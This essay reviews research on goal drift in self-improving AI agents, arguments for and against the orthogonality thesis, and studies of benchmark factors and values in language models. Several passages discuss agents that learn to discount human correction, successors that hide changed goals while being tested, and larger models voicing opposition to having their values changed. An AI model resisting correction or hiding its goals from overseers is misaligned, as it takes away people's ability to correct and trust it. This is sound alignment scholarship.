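| Step | Possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.68 |
| 61 | 5.56 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 5.56 units sixty steps ahead counts as only 0.01 units today, which is within the agent's margin of error, so it might accept a rewrite now that will ruin more than half of its prospects later. An agent that cared more about the future would deteriorate more slowly. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the formula doesn't reach a total loss until after step 900.

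Other kinds of error don't get worse with time. Suppose an agent always chooses perfectly, but its utility function misjudges each step by at most 0.01. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, Tětek and colleagues find that it loses at most about 0.2 units out of 10, however long it runs. It keeps making the same mistake because it preserves its slightly wrong goal as carefully as it would the right one. The loss also doesn't grow with time if the agent has a slightly wrong picture of the environment or a slightly wrong discount rate.

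These are worst cases, in which the agent's errors fall in the most damaging places, it can rewrite anything at any moment, and nobody corrects it. Errors that were partly random or occasionally corrected would probably do less damage. But every real program makes some suboptimal choices, so the theorem that ideal agents keep their goals doesn't guarantee that real ones will.

### Losing the ability to learn

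Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that keep enlarging the set of models they can use to fit data. Suppose an agent has ten examples, each a number labeled yes or no, and separates them with a curve. A straight line can fit only some patterns of labels. If the agent keeps allowing itself more complicated curves, its fit to the ten examples never gets worse, and with polynomials of degree nine it can fit any labels, even random ones. By then, a perfect fit is no assurance that the curve will label an eleventh example correctly.

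Statisticians measure this flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of models can fit however someone labels them. Wang and colleagues consider the set of all models that an agent could reach through its own rewrites. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. Under this guarantee, an agent with enough examples will predict almost as well as the best model in the set, whatever process produced the examples. An agent can lose the guarantee by approving every rewrite that improves its fit.

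Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions. A rewrite must beat the current version on separate test data by a clear margin, and it must stay within a set of models whose capacity was limited in advance. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then reduces the true error rate by at least a chosen amount, which also limits the number of rewrites. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best model in the set has a rate of 10 per cent, and each rewrite must gain at least one percentage point, the agent can make at most twenty. The agent must also be unable to weaken the rule, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully solved that problem.

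An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well, because the guarantee covers every possible source of data, including very unhelpful ones. Large neural networks, for example, often predict well even though they are flexible enough to fit random labels. The theorem identifies a risk that is the same for all goals, but it doesn't show how often real agents would run into it.

Wang and colleagues' later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), applies the idea to human correction. If an agent learns both from rewards for its work and from people's corrections, and the corrections tend to reduce its rewards, it may gradually edit itself to give them less weight. It could keep doing its job well and passing familiar tests while corrections had less and less effect. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent resists correction to protect its goal, whereas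 this one might become hard to correct just by pursuing better results.

### Rising scores and falling ability

Few developers can prove that a new version is better, so they usually rely on automatic tests. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic test can always reach a verdict and also be right about every possible rewrite. Their proof constructs a program that contains a copy of the test and runs it on itself. If the test would accept the program, the program performs badly, and if the test would reject it, the program performs well. Either verdict is wrong. Making the test partly random doesn't help, and keeping it secret only makes such a program harder to find. (A human reviewer is not an automatic test, so the theorem doesn't apply to one.)

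A time limit removes this particular trap, because the program has to finish running the test before it can decide how to behave, and the test takes longer than the limit allows. With a time limit and a fixed list of candidates, a test can reliably find any candidate that scores higher, but the score is then only a proxy for real ability.

Suppose a program solves six of ten tasks, but only three within the time limit. Its successor solves four tasks, all within the limit. The successor passes the test because the measured score rises from 3 to 4, even though the true score falls from 6 to 4.

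Moser and colleagues show that this can happen at every step of a long series of versions. In their construction, each new version solves one more task quickly but can no longer solve another at all. With ten tasks, the series looks like this.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
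| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Nobody in this example is trying to cheat, and the agent's goal never changes. Testing new versions against saved old ones revealed the problem in the yeast, but it wouldn't help here, because version 5 beats every ancestor on the timed test. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a much longer time limit, so that the slow solutions count again. The example proves only that such a decline is possible, but *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that acceptance scores can rise in practice while correctness, as measured by an outside check, falls.

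### What this implies for value drift

The same thing could happen to final goals if an agent tests its successors for loyalty. Suppose the paperclip agent watches each new version for a day before approving it. Version 41, which also values staples, might spend that day making paperclips slightly faster than version 40 and reveal its interest in staples only when wire is scarce. An ideal agent would foresee this and reject version 41, unless its extra speed would make up for the paperclips lost to staples. A limited agent would see only the faster work and could approve version 41, which would then have no reason of its own to undo the change.

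This kind of drift could change a goal in any direction, within limits set by the losses that Tětek and colleagues calculate, which depend on the size of the agent's errors and on how much it discounts the future. If the paperclip agent and the proof agent both drifted, these results would give no reason to expect their goals to become more alike. Convergence would need some other cause. For example, customers might reward the same behaviour in both agents, or becoming more intelligent might itself change what agents want. One possible cause of the second kind is that, as Bostrom notes in a footnote, an agent may have to restate its goal when it changes its basic picture of what the world contains.

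## Arguments that intelligence changes final goals

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that becoming more intelligent would change what an agent ultimately wants, and a few think it would change every agent in the same direction. If the paperclip agent and the proof agent came to want the same thing, self-improvement would have a direction that didn't depend on their original goals.

### Armstrong's case for orthogonality

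In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, and he defends this by describing ways to construct them. He concedes that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Much like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals that concern the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people who would like it to be less efficient, and for goals that are too complicated to use, such as a goal the agent would need twenty years to look up each time. He does not claim that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary freely over time.

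His main argument has four steps, where G is any goal outside the exceptions.

1. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, needs impossible amounts of computing power, but it can pursue any goal that someone can turn into a reward.
2. Imagine an agent like AIXI, with goal G, that sets out to design a program which could run in our world and would serve G.
3. With its vast intelligence, it would succeed.
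4. So a highly intelligent program with goal G can exist, even though its imagined designer can't.

Someone who thinks no such program is possible will deny step 3. Armstrong argues that this is implausible, because the denier would have to hold that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a thorough knowledge of AI would fail to build an efficient program with goal G, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Since a society that badly wanted to achieve G would itself be an intelligent system with that goal, the denier would also have to hold that it couldn't achieve G. Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about people, some of whom will do almost anything for enough money or at gunpoint.

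He also turns the gun example into a design for a program. One simple part measures progress toward G and is set to erase the rest if there isn't enough. The rest is a capable planner whose main goal is to survive, so it works for G. For superintelligent systems, he uses an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A less intelligent AI that wants paperclips could ask the oracle which of its options would yield the most, and then take that option. Together they would act like a superintelligence that wants paperclips. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence can't want paperclips has to explain why nobody could build an oracle, or why it would stop working when its user wanted paperclips.

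The oracle argument is good evidence that the combination is possible, but gives little reason to think it would last. If the oracle developed goals of its own, the weaker AI might not be able to control it. Armstrong admits a similar limit to another of his designs, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence. That design fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

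Armstrong also argues against convergence, the idea that all superintelligent AIs built by humans would end up with one of a few goals. An AI with goal G has a reason to build successors that share G, so convergence would have to happen even to agents that foresaw it and tried to prevent it. He also asks why agents that fail to preserve G should end up with the same few goals, when accidents and bugs could just as well give them many different ones.

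### Two notions of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how people use orthogonality in arguments about the dangers of AI. (A different Müller co-wrote *Evolvable AI*.) They state the standard argument as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI threatens the survival of humanity.

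Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise, that superintelligent AI could escape human control, is about general intelligence. The second, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. A generally intelligent AI given the goal of making paperclips could consider questions beyond that task, presumably including whether paperclips are worth making. An AI that could never ask this might keep its goal, but it might also be too limited to escape human control.

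Armstrong defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations. That would include outwitting people and understanding their moral arguments, so his definition seems to fit both premises. An agent that asks whether paperclips are worth making also needs a standard for answering. If its only standard is how many paperclips result, it will conclude that they are.

Müller and Cannon's objection would be much stronger if reflection supplied its own standard. Armstrong mentions one proposal, from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of all others. Armstrong leaves aside the debate about whether morality is objective, because nobody can currently settle it by observation. This leaves a modest gap in his case. It is modest because even if Gewirth were right about what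 consistency requires, an efficient paperclip maker might not care about being consistent in that way.

### Land on means and ends

The British philosopher Nick Land rejects orthogonality more completely. His blog post *Against Orthogonality* starts from the tendencies that Omohundro expected in almost any advanced AI, such as self-preservation, efficiency and the pursuit of resources. Omohundro treated these as means, but Land claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*). The rough summary of his argument that follows also draws on his other posts.

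1. Every final goal in nature began as a means to something else, and grew until creatures wanted it for its own sake.
2. Purposes can't come from anywhere outside nature.
3. A mind devoted to increasing its own intelligence will outcompete a mind tied to any other end.
4. So the only lasting end is intelligence that improves itself.

The first premise is plausible. A taste for sweetness helped our ancestors find energy-rich food, and parents' love kept their children alive. But once a means has become an end, it no longer depends on its original purpose. Parents who learn why love evolved don't start wanting copies of their genes instead. The process Land describes has also produced creatures with many different final goals, few of which have much to do with intelligence.

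Pollack thinks Land can't know that the second premise is true. He adds that if it is true, he is free to choose any goals he likes, perhaps the health and happiness of human societies. So the first two premises don't favour intelligence over anything else, and the conclusion depends on the third.

Land supports the third premise partly with a thought experiment. In the usual version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he now opposes killing. Land instead imagines a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing this pill is self-defeating, because it means trusting something more than intelligence, and Gandhi would need intelligence to defend that choice.

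The computer engineer Wei Dai replies that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what preserving his values would mean. This reply seems right, because Gandhi can refuse one risky method without giving up on becoming more intelligent.

Land also notes that humans did not stay devoted to spreading their genes, though evolution shaped them. He takes this as evidence that nobody can bind an intelligent mind to an outside purpose, while Yudkowsky cites it as evidence that it is hard to give an AI the goal one intends. The example fits Yudkowsky's conclusion better, since the humans who stopped trying to spread their genes pursued many different things.

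### The selection argument

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace (2026), a pseudonymous follower of Land, restates Land's view as a prediction about competition. Lumpenspace accepts that intelligence doesn't make agents moral and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but claims that it would probably not last. On this view, when self-improving agents compete in rich environments, the advantage goes to those whose goals lead directly to more intelligence, more options and better models of the world.

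The main reason is that a goal like making paperclips takes work to keep as an agent becomes more intelligent. "Paperclip" is a convenient category for people who use paperclips, but as the agent learns more physics, it has to keep translating that category into new terms and working out which arrangements of matter count. It also has to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject rewrites that would make its motives more competitive. An agent that wants intelligence for its own sake avoids this work.

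Whether this makes the paperclip agent lose depends on how the amount of computing power it uses for translation grows. Suppose it and a rival each start with 100 units of computing power, the rival uses none for translation, and whatever they don't use for translation doubles every year. If the paperclip agent always uses a tenth of what it has, after fifty years it has about half of one per cent as much as the rival. If it instead uses 10 units every year, it never falls below 80 per cent of the rival's size. The second case may be closer to the truth, because a definition of "paperclip" doesn't get longer as the agent gets bigger, and the agent could do most of its planning in terms of energy and computing power.

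An earlier essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, mainly argues that making paperclips also takes resources, so an AI that stopped making useless paperclips would get better at existing and displace the rest. It compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point. A patient agent could avoid most of this disadvantage by making no paperclips until its rivals were gone. In this essay, the winner is the agent that is best at existing, which need not be the most intelligent one, so the two arguments from selection predict different final goals.

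According to lumpenspace, competition favors intelligence because intelligence is fitness across niches, whereas a claw is an adaptation to one. The history of life doesn't support the claim that competition favors intelligence, since bacteria remain extremely successful without brains and tapeworms do well with very simple nervous systems.

One commenter on lumpenspace's post makes a similar point about ants, which succeed by being well adapted to their surroundings. Small programs can easily copy themselves and adopt useful tricks from one another, so huge numbers of fast, simple agents might beat a few very intelligent ones. Another critic points out that thinking uses energy, so selection should remove any intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. The winners might then be locust-like machines, just intelligent enough to spread through space and consume what they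 find.

In reply, Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher influenced by Land, says that humans use more energy than ants but can also do far more, and that the winning side in a large conflict would probably combine simple parts with very intelligent ones. The post adds that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That seems optimistic, given that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated. The critics' objection holds even if ants would lose some contests, as long as simple agents often survive alongside intelligent ones, because then selection doesn't push every lineage toward intelligence.

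Agents may also be able to restrain selection. A commenter on Land's work gives the examples of an immune system that defeats infections and a world government that decides how the future should go. Bodies restrain competition among their own cells for decades, although this can fail, as it does in cancer. According to lumpenspace, the only alternative to selection is a world that has stopped changing, but a government could forbid AIs to copy themselves without permission and still fund new science.

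### A single dominant agent

Selection also becomes much weaker if one agent defeats all the others. An AI that wanted paperclips might win once and then prevent any rival from arising. This possibility is "the real crux" for lumpenspace, who answers that ruling forever would still require a great deal of intelligence, because the ruler would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants.

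That is probably true, but it only shows that the ruler would need intelligence as a means. It could meet all of these demands and still want paperclips. Selection could continue among the ruler's copies and internal parts, but it needn't favour constant self-improvement. In Harris's model, for example, copies that never change can come to make up nearly the whole population.

The post also argues that it is contradictory for an agent to be thoughtful enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the agent could notice this and not mind, just as most people who learn why they like sugar go on liking it. Giving up paperclips would still be a mistake by the standard of its current goal, however it came to have that goal.

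Unusually for this debate, the post lists findings that would count against its own argument:

- Increasingly capable models keep their exact training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals and don't drift toward expanding their options.
- In complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals.
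- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.
- A single agent locks in a simple goal before selection can act on it.

The list mostly contrasts goals that stay fixed with goals that move toward intelligence, but goals could also drift in many directions. Evidence of such drift would count equally against a lasting paperclip goal and against Land's view.

Some readers objected that the post attacks a view nobody holds, because people who worry about AI already expect goals to be hard to preserve. The author answered that these people should then expect a paperclip goal to be just as hard to preserve as a good one. This is a fair point, and the difficulty of preserving goals makes an AI less likely to want exactly paperclips forever. But an AI that lost its paperclip goal could end up with another goal that is just as bad for humans.

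### Goals that shift without converging

Taylor takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Land's. She states Land's view precisely as the *diagonality thesis*, which says that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She rejects both this and strong orthogonality in favour of an *obliqueness thesis*, which says that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same.

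| View | What happens as the two agents become more intelligent |
|---|---|
| Strong orthogonality | One can go on wanting paperclips and the other proofs, with no extra difficulty |
| Obliqueness | Both goals tend to change, but they don't become the same |
| Diagonality | Both goals tend toward the same one |

She objects to diagonality on the grounds that even ideally rational agents can have different utility functions, and different beliefs about questions that no evidence could settle. She also offers several arguments against strong orthogonality and describes them as intuitive, not mathematically rigorous.

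One argument starts from bounded rationality, which is reasoning with limited time and computing power. Agents with low intelligence can't work out everything their beliefs and preferences imply, so they are usually inconsistent. They tend to become more consistent as their intelligence increases, partly because others can exploit inconsistencies. Some combinations of intelligence and goals are therefore more awkward than others.

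Becoming consistent can change what an agent wants. For example, Omohundro's traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Reversing any one of these preferences would make the traveller consistent, and its favourite city would then be Memphis, New York or Chicago, depending on which one it reversed. So although wanting paperclips and wanting proofs can be equally consistent, as a defender of strong orthogonality could point out, becoming consistent can affect more than the form of a goal. This is a small example of obliqueness, because more intelligence gives the traveller a reason to change its preferences but doesn't determine the result.

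### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor's next argument is that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that an agent gives to the world being in state $w$, and let $U(w,a)$ be how much it values the result of action $a$ in that state. A second agent, with probabilities $P'$ and values $U'$, will make all the same choices if, for some positive number $k$,

$$P'(w)\,U'(w,a) = k\,P(w)\,U(w,a)$$

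in every state and for every action.

Suppose a factory on the coast would make 10 paperclips in a calm year and none in a stormy one, while a factory inland would always make 6. One agent thinks calm and stormy years are equally likely and values all paperclips equally. It scores the coast at 5 and inland at 6. Another agent thinks a calm year is twice as likely as a stormy one, but values a paperclip twice as much if it is made in a stormy year. It scores the coast at about 6.7 and inland at 8. Both build inland, and nobody could tell from their choices which agent had which beliefs and values.

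Hardly anyone thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence. Taylor argues that if we can redescribe an agent's beliefs as values, values are unlikely to be independent of intelligence either. She also uses this argument against Yudkowsky's case for the strong form in his Arbital entry, where aliens pay a million dollars for each paperclip. The example replaces a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about payment, so it already relies on the two being interchangeable. A more intelligent person would also revise their beliefs about what the aliens would pay for.

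Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from bounded rationality, and the factory example shows why. If both agents hear the same weather forecast and update correctly, their choices will still match. Only the beliefs an agent holds before seeing any evidence can stand in for values. An ideal agent could keep those initial beliefs and its utility function fixed however much it learned.

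She answers that real minds have no such fixed part, because they can't see at once what all their beliefs imply. She models this with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a betting market among programs, while a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, and the market's probabilities for these can converge to different numbers, which counts against diagonality. But the algorithm can't always identify these statements in advance, and it keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit its other beliefs. If some of the statements were about what is valuable, its values would change as it reasoned.

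Engineers could instead store the goal in a separate part of the program, as the Gödel machine does. Taylor doubts that a simple separation would hold in a powerful system. A large search for useful programs may find one that has its own goals and takes over from the system that found it, somewhat like the viruses that competed inside the yeast cells. This is a reason to distrust some designs, but it doesn't show that every design would fail.

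### Goals that lose their meaning

Taylor's remaining argument concerns an agent's *ontology*, the categories in which it describes the world. An agent has to state its goal in such categories. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains that if an agent replaces its ontology, its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. The agent has to resolve this before it can plan how to achieve the goal.

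The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and increase church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that souls don't exist. Tegmark sees a conflict between two aims an advanced AI is expected to have, improving its model of the world and preserving its goal.

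The heaven example is less decisive than it looks. An AI that still gave souls a one-in-a-million chance of existing might go on promoting church attendance, because its choices could affect its goal only if souls exist. The goal would stop guiding its choices only if the AI were completely certain that souls don't exist.

Partial failures of meaning are probably more common. The paperclip agent might recognise paperclips by their shape, their metal and their ability to hold paper. In an office, these three tests give nearly the same count. Suppose the agent later learns to build the same shape out of a few thousand atoms, far too small to hold any paper. It might then count trillions of paperclips by shape and none by function. Its old goal never had to distinguish between the tests and doesn't determine which one to use, so two copies of the agent could learn the same physics and come to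 want different things.

De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such cases, and discusses possible approaches. Taylor finds the known solutions unsatisfying and suspects there may be no good one, though she says a satisfactory solution would change her mind about this argument.

It isn't clear how often new knowledge changes people's goals. A commenter on the 2026 post says that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics. Another answers that gaining or losing a belief in God can greatly change a person's goals. The difference seems to be whether the goal depends on the idea that changed. If so, a general rise in intelligence would affect some goals much more than others.

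If learning more about the world made some tractable goals especially hard to keep, that would be a problem for strong orthogonality, which implies that none are. An agent that wants to prove theorems could keep its goal after almost any discovery in physics, because the rules for a valid proof don't refer to matter. An agent that wants to make paperclips would have harder decisions to make about what its goal meant, and one that wants to save souls would have harder ones still.

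Tegmark thinks that the only goals certain to stay well defined are those stated in physical quantities. His examples include the fraction of all matter that is in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. If that is definable, the fraction in the form of paperclips presumably is too. The paperclip agent might then need to decide only a few borderline cases, which weakens the argument that translating its goal would be difficult. His other examples, such as computing capacity and the ability to predict the future, are closer to Land's ideal. He recommends none of them as a goal, because none guarantees that humans survive.

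He also suggests that an AI which understood itself might find its programmed goal banal, just as people who use contraception ignore the "goal" of their genes. But by his own account, people have always been loyal to feelings that once served that goal, rather than to the goal itself. By the same reasoning, an AI would stay loyal to whatever its training had given it, even if that differed from what its designers wanted, and understanding the difference wouldn't necessarily change its mind.

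If Land were right about where intelligence leads, designers' choices about an AI's goals would make little difference in the long run. Wei Dai points out that Taylor's view doesn't have this consequence. As long as superintelligent AIs can end up with different values, and humans could accept only some of those values as their own, the goals designers give them matter as much as ever. Dai places Taylor closer to Yudkowsky than to Land on that practical question.

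Taylor's very rough guess is that intelligence and values are almost diagonal, although she says it is unclear what question that guess answers. She compares designing an AI to steering a boat in a current, where it is a mistake either to ignore the current or to stop steering. A designer would therefore need to know how strongly greater intelligence pushes on a particular goal and in which direction, but neither her arguments nor Land's provide a way to measure that.

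## Comparisons across trained models

Companies have trained hundreds of language models, so researchers can check whether more capable models differ from weaker ones in the same ways, and whether the models' values have also become more alike. People, not the models, decided what to train, keep and release, so the record is closer to dog breeding than to the paperclip agent's hundred rewrites of itself.

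### A general factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain the pattern. Researchers can look for the same pattern in trained models using a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They rescale the columns to the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If it captures most of the variation, one number per model is enough to predict most of that model's scores fairly well.

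If every pair among $k$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With twelve benchmarks, the first component's share is 8 per cent when $r$ is 0, 54 per cent when $r$ is 0.5, and 81 per cent when $r$ is 0.79. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a result close to the last case on a public leaderboard, where the average correlation was 0.79 and the first component's share was 79 per cent.

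Other estimates vary widely. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent from a small set of well-known tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for a single factor, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
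|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at several effort settings) | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Dozens, from 2023 onward | About 50% |

For people, according to Krakauer, the figure is usually 40 to 60 per cent. Epoch AI's set is the most varied of the four, with tests of video understanding and computer use alongside mathematics, which may be why its figure is the lowest. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores. Studies disagree on the number of factors as well as the size of the biggest one. Zhu lists earlier studies that found one, three and eight, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that aren't diverse enough for this kind of analysis.

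Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models' ability and benchmarks' difficulty on a single scale. Epoch AI defends the single score on the grounds that different benchmarks rank models similarly. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, such as coding and mathematics.

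### What release dates do to the factor

A large general factor can appear even when abilities trade off against each other. Here are four invented models.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 10 | 20 |
| Old B | 20 | 10 |
| New A | 80 | 90 |
| New B | 90 | 80 |

In each generation, the model that is better at coding is worse at mathematics. But the newer models are better at both, so the correlation between the two abilities across all four models is 0.96, and the first principal component captures 98 per cent of the variance.

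Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date by subtracting from each score the part that release date predicted. The main factor's share of the variance shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the data are compatible with anything from no fall to one of more than 30 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are better partly because their makers learned how to build better ones. A general factor therefore probably remains among models of the same age, but its size is uncertain.

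Krakauer instead split the models by period. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models specialised for reasoning arrived. The later group contains only four models, so the drop may not hold up.

### The second dimension is mostly one company

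Epoch AI also found a second component after the general factor, though it was only borderline significant. It had high positive weights on computer-operation and office tasks, and negative weights on video and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as that of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claudes.

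Epoch AI uses this to distinguish between two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark tables. Claude's uneven profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

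That profile already looks out of date. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led its physics reasoning test in November 2026. This result is consistent with both hypotheses, since Anthropic might have worked specifically on physics, or its general improvements might have carried over to physics.

Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict a model's score on a held-out benchmark. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the model's other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, slightly less than the 81 per cent explained by three factors. The average did better than the three factors when the prediction methods were based on decision trees, but those methods fitted worse overall.

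These comparisons also depend on who chooses the tests. Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* both used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sets of tests. The firm also changes its index regularly. In October 2026 it dropped three benchmarks, added two and upgraded three more (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter of the index. The general quarter includes a measure of how well models avoid making things up, which counts for 5 per cent of the whole index.

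### How often models guess

If Artificial Analysis had built an index mainly out of that 5 per cent, the ranking would look very different. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions across many subjects and lets models decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

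so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it doesn't get right. These are the figures from autumn 2026, some of them from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
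| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

Astra, Opus and Carbon were within a few points of one another on Artificial Analysis's general index in November, yet their guessing rates differ severalfold. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8 per cent. The rate also has not moved steadily as OpenAI's models improved. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92 to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable still and has a rate of 59 per cent, although Artificial Analysis had revised the questions in between.

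Whether guessing is a fault depends on what someone wants from the answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-c$ and no answer scores 0, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. On a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always raises the expected score. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be at least 90 per cent sure before recommending a dose. More knowledge helps in both cases, but the confidence needed before answering is different.

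So a model's capability does little to determine its threshold for answering, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. This is a modest example, since such a threshold is much easier to adjust than a final goal, and developers may have rewarded different thresholds.

### Do their values converge?

The best-known evidence on values is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving money or an event in world politics, and asked models over and over which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, so that a habit of picking whatever came first would count as indifference. Then they fitted a model in which outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and

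$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If $x$ is ahead by 1 and each variance is one half, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models fitted this formula better. They also had fewer circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller, and in the largest models cycles made up less than 1 per cent of the triples tested. The fitted utilities of capable models resembled one another more than those of weak models did, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence. Larger models also expressed more opposition to future changes in their values. Bostrom would predict this of an agent protecting its goals, though a model could equally have learned to give such answers from its training text.

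If the convergence is real, it's the closest thing to support for Land found in trained models. But part of it could come from a drop in measurement noise. Suppose the preferences of two weak models have a true correlation of 0.8, but the models answer so erratically that only 30 per cent of the variance in their measured utilities is real. The measured correlation will be about 0.24. If the real share rises to 90 per cent, the measured correlation rises to 0.72, even though neither model's preferences have changed. Greater coherence alone would look like convergence, so one has to correct for coherence before concluding that values moved.

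The forced choice is another weak point. GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries many times more than lives in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reran that comparison with an option to call the outcomes equal, and the model mostly chose that option. They also found that small changes in how survey questions are presented can greatly change a model's apparent values. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (2025), the blogger Arctotherium repeated the exchange-rate experiment on newer models. When forced to choose, most of them still traded off lives unequally by race and sex, but xAI's Grok 4 Fast treated them roughly equally, which looks like a difference between developers.

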